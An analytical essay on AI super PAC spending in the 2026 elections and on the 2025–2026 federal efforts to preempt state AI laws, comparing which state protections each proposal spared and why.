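The networks' advertising makes the results even harder to interpret. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that some of their advertisements in Texas never mentioned AI. A voter who chose a candidate after seeing one may not have known that AI money was involved, let alone what the donors wanted. AI also ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a Blue Rose Research survey, although it had risen more than any other issue.

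### What the elections can show about law

None of these results could have affected laws that states had already passed. The last state to enact a frontier safety law was Illinois, in July, and the members of Congress elected in November take office in January 2027. If the money affected the laws of 2025 and 2026, it did so because legislators feared what the super PACs might spend against them.

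Legislators' fear of campaign spending would be hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves little trace. White told WYSU that a major purpose of such spending is to send a message to other candidates. The precedent is the cryptocurrency industry, whose political group Fairshake spent heavily in 2024. In 2025, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

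The available evidence suggests Leading the Future frightened few state politicians. The Illinois House voted unanimously for a bill stricter than California's after the group had singled out Bores, although OpenAI's support also made the bill safer to vote for. In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his primary for the state senate. New York offers stronger evidence that the industry's money had an effect, since Hochul weakened the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. But Bores and his colleagues had passed the bill months earlier, and Hochul could also copy California's law and had New York's own technology companies to listen to, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the campaign influenced her.

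Leading the Future also seems to have concluded that the tactic failed. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate the same way. It finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money in state elections may matter more, because state legislatures write most AI laws and their races are much cheaper. By mid-August AI super PACs were spending heavily on these races (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), and WYSU reports that Meta and Google both back one that focuses on California's legislative races. The $79 million total does not include that spending. What Leading the Future spent against one congressional candidate could pay for many state campaigns, and the winners will vote on the AI bills of 2027.

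## Whose protections were spared in the push to override state AI laws?

A federal preemption law would put every group's state protections at risk in a single vote. Its drafters must decide which state laws to leave alone, which to replace with federal rules and which to override without a replacement. Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly proposed such laws since May 2025, sometimes with Democratic partners. None has passed, but the exemptions and trades they offered are good evidence of whose support the drafters wanted to keep.

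### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. The moratorium exempted criminal penalties, so most state laws against sexual deepfakes would have survived. It also exempted general laws that also cover AI. States could not have enforced rules written for chatbots or hiring software. Congress offered no federal rules in their place, and Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing."

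In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, now asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Both groups were defending the states' power to legislate on any subject. Parents had a narrower concern, and hundreds of them joined the open letters that Encode organized. Musicians had an ally in Marsha Blackburn, who said at a May hearing that Tennessee needed the protections in its ELVIS Act and that Congress should not impose a moratorium until it had passed a federal equivalent.

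At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, people's names and likenesses, and deceptive practices. But the exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any serious duty on a chatbot company burdens an AI system, so critics feared the condition would defeat the exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, saying Congress should not block the states before passing laws such as KOSA, the children's online safety bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

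The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Several other Republicans, including Josh Hawley, had already objected to it, and once Blackburn withdrew her support, its supporters had little reason to back it in a recorded vote they would lose. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November. They hoped to put it in the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed.

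Credit for the vote is hard to divide. The governors and attorneys general would have opposed the moratorium no matter what it exempted, and they gave Republican senators a respectable reason to vote against their leaders. The parents' and musicians' influence is easier to see in the compromise, which Cruz wrote to win over one senator who had taken up both causes.

### The December order and the March framework

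Trump then tried to act without Congress. As Brennen recounts, his executive order of December 11, 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome." It also directed the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

The order directed the president's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure, and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Likeness laws, which the June compromise had exempted, were not included. These exemptions limited only what the advisers could propose. The order did not forbid the task force to sue over a child-safety law, although the Justice Department's first intervention was against Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which the order had criticized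 by name on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress, a court or an agency using power Congress gave it can displace one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December on roughly these grounds. EPIC also argues that agencies cannot erase state AI laws.

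In a national policy framework published in March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. It also recommended federal safeguards for children and federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas.

Fraud victims rely mostly on laws that never mention AI, so the framework's exemption for "general" laws would have left most of their protections in place. A statute written specifically for chatbots, such as California's SB 243, does not clearly count as general, so the framework seems to have offered parents a narrower exemption than the order had.

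### Did the exemptions change what states passed?

Brennen suggests that the exemptions may have softened the order's chilling effect and steered legislators toward exempt subjects, because legislators could see which bills the federal government was unlikely to attack. The surge in chatbot laws fits this, but the Raines' lawsuit had already drawn attention to chatbots, and Brennen's center had predicted that they would be the busiest subject of 2026.

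Data centers are a better test, because the order exempted them even though no comparable case was in the news. States had enacted 28 data center laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025, so the exemption did not noticeably raise the number. For 15 years these laws had mostly granted tax breaks, but many of the 2026 laws protect electricity customers or require more oversight, including in Republican states such as Alabama and Oklahoma. Rising electricity bills could explain this shift even if the order had no effect.

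Consumer protection is evidence against the idea. The order did not exempt it as a category, yet Republican-led and Democratic-led states passed new laws on subjects such as health insurers' use of AI. Connecticut and Nebraska regulated dynamic pricing, in which software adjusts prices to demand or to the customer.

The order may have discouraged some states from passing any AI law. The number of states that had enacted one by July 1 fell by about a quarter from the year before, while the number of laws fell by only a tenth. If the threat to broadband money was responsible, states with more to lose should have held back. Brennen calculated that once California acted, as it since has, states with an AI law would be due $873.7 million on average and those without one $779.6 million. Before California acted, the pattern was the reverse, with averages of $742.2 million and $920.9 million. He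 found no clear partisan pattern either, since 61% of the states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws and 69% of those under full Democratic control had.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other House members, two from each party, joined them. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, persuaded her.

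The draft offered the AI-safety network more than any state had. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, much as they do under California's SB 53, but violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Independent auditors would also examine the companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

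Bullock, who researches catastrophic risks, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed. He was most interested in the power it would give a federal agency to write detailed rules. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which rewards auditors for being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones. It could also set a minimum standard for safety frameworks, whereas xAI can comply with California's law by having a very general framework. Bullock also found gaps in the draft. It was unclear whether a company had to act on an auditor's findings, and whistleblowers were protected only if they reported a violation of federal law.

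In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said this would override California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking, and would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan argued that states could still regulate how people use AI, including uses that discriminate, deceive or harm consumers.

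Bullock thinks the courts would read the clause more broadly. The draft's definition of development includes training a model, adjusting it later and deciding whether it is safe to release. Judges also tend to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which California could not regulate. A chatbot law aimed at "operators" might similarly fail if a company could comply only by retraining its model. A requirement to display a crisis line would probably survive, since a company can add one after training, but a rule against encouraging emotional dependence would be at greater risk.

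On this reading, the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's weakened 2026 act and a Texas ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It might also override children's chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

### Who objected, and what they changed

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labor. On June 16, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. The next day, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible urged Trahan to reconsider it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

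Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had begun advertising in Massachusetts against preemption before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, said the bill would turn the minimum set by state law into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but said state laws did far more for children and consumers.

Safety groups were thus rejecting a stronger version of their own rules, partly to protect other people's. They also objected because the freeze would have stopped states from passing stricter frontier laws until about 2029. Bullock thought most of the safety community would have accepted a narrower trade that replaced only the state frontier laws with federal ones. He also thought it made no political sense for a bill to override child safety laws and others with "politically potent constituencies"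 while offering those constituencies nothing.

The sponsors seem to have agreed, and on July 23 they introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Representative Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill. But ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

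The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines a catastrophe much as SB 53 does. The only state laws clearly at risk were therefore those the safety network had won.

### The White House offers a trade

While the House debated its draft, the White House was negotiating a different deal with senators. It would accept KOSA, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI regulation for three years, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), which cites Axios. Blackburn, who led the work on the text, had told the Senate a year earlier to pass federal protections for children before blocking state AI laws, so the offer came close to meeting her terms.

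The trade would have suited performers better than parents. NO FAKES would itself override future state laws on replicas, so performers would lose little more by accepting a general freeze. Parents could have lost their state chatbot laws in exchange for KOSA's duty, which would apply to social media platforms rather than chatbot companies. The reported offer contained nothing for civil-rights groups or for workers managed by automated systems.

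Free-speech groups objected to the online safety bills, and the negotiations produced no law.

### The September talks

By late summer the argument had moved toward national security. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a powerful model, and during the summer several companies' models broke into outside systems. Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began drafting a bill on catastrophic risk.

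*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report, describes a draft bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

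These terms went further than any state's frontier law, but Cruz did not treat the subject as the most urgent. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

On September 16 a coalition wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories to the letter, published by ARI (2026), included Encode and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter mentioned further safeguards for children's chatbots only as another issue that deserved attention. Children's and consumer groups were again supporting a demand about catastrophic risk, although the request to preserve state law also benefited them.

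Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee could not act until the lame-duck session after the election.

### After the midterms

As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden any state AI law. The FRONTIER Act is still in its House committees and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

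Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which makes broad preemption much less likely, but they cannot easily pass their own rules either. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote in a letter of November 19 that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican votes plus two-thirds of the House to override a veto. Trump is therefore in a strong position to demand preemption in return for his signature.

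In the letter, published by his office (2026), Senator Hickenlooper asks the next majority leader for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. He wants outside evaluation of AI models and protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He also proposes a select committee on AI. He mentions jobs, energy bills and water, but not chatbots, deepfakes or discrimination. His letter is not a party program, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats as still debating how to proceed.

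### What the exemptions followed

| Proposal | State laws spared | Offered in return | State laws exposed | Who mobilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Child safety, likeness and deception, if not too burdensome | Broadband money | Most other AI laws, for five years | Parents, musicians, governors, attorneys general |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Child safety, data centers, states' own use of AI | Nothing | Discrimination and frontier safety above all | EPIC, among others |
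| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws on children, fraud and consumers | Federal rules on children and replicas | Laws on AI development | EPIC, among others |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on the use of AI | Federal frontier rules and audits | Frontier and training-data laws; perhaps chatbot laws | Safety and consumer groups, unions, state legislators |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Not settled | KOSA, NO FAKES, age verification | State AI laws, for three years | Free-speech groups |
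| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Everything outside catastrophic risk | Federal frontier rules and audits | Frontier laws | ARI, seeking changes |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not published | A duty of care and a power to block models | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Safety, children's and consumer groups |

Organized victims explain part of this pattern. Children and performers had both famous cases and organizations behind them, and they received most of the exemptions and offers. Civil-rights groups were at least as well organized but had few victims whom senators could name, and nobody offered them anything comparable. But the order also spared states' own use of AI, which has no victims' movement behind it. That exemption probably reflects respect for state governments, or a wish not to provoke them.

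Bipartisan support explains less than it seems to about which protections were spared. Republican states had not yet passed companion-chatbot laws when Trump signed the order, although their senators and attorneys general had taken up the issue. Performers had support from both parties, and Tennessee's legislature had passed the ELVIS Act unanimously, but the order did not list likeness laws among the protections to be spared. In Illinois, every House member who voted on the frontier bill supported it, yet Congress still proposed to override it.

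The cost to developers explains the limits on the exemptions better than it explains who received them. The 2025 compromise protected child-safety laws only if they were not too burdensome, and the 2026 framework protected only general child-safety laws. The trade in June would also have put much of the cost of protecting children on social media companies. But low cost does not explain why the order spared data center laws, because blocking a data center can cost an AI company far more than requiring a warning on a chatbot.

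National security concerns gave frontier safety some of the political support that victims had won for protecting children. Before the Mythos model appeared, the main preemption proposals offered the safety network almost nothing. Within five months, House members had proposed federal audits and senators were discussing a power to block models. Obernolte was already working on a bill before Mythos, but the model's appearance helped him find a Democratic partner.

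But the usual concession for children was to let states keep their laws, while for frontier safety it was to replace state laws with federal ones, since a threat to the whole country is a natural subject for the federal government. The security argument therefore made California's, New York's and Illinois's laws easier to override. A federal replacement could be much stronger, but its value would depend on who ran it. The June draft would have put the Commerce Department in charge. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled doubt about AI safety concerns, as Bullock notes.
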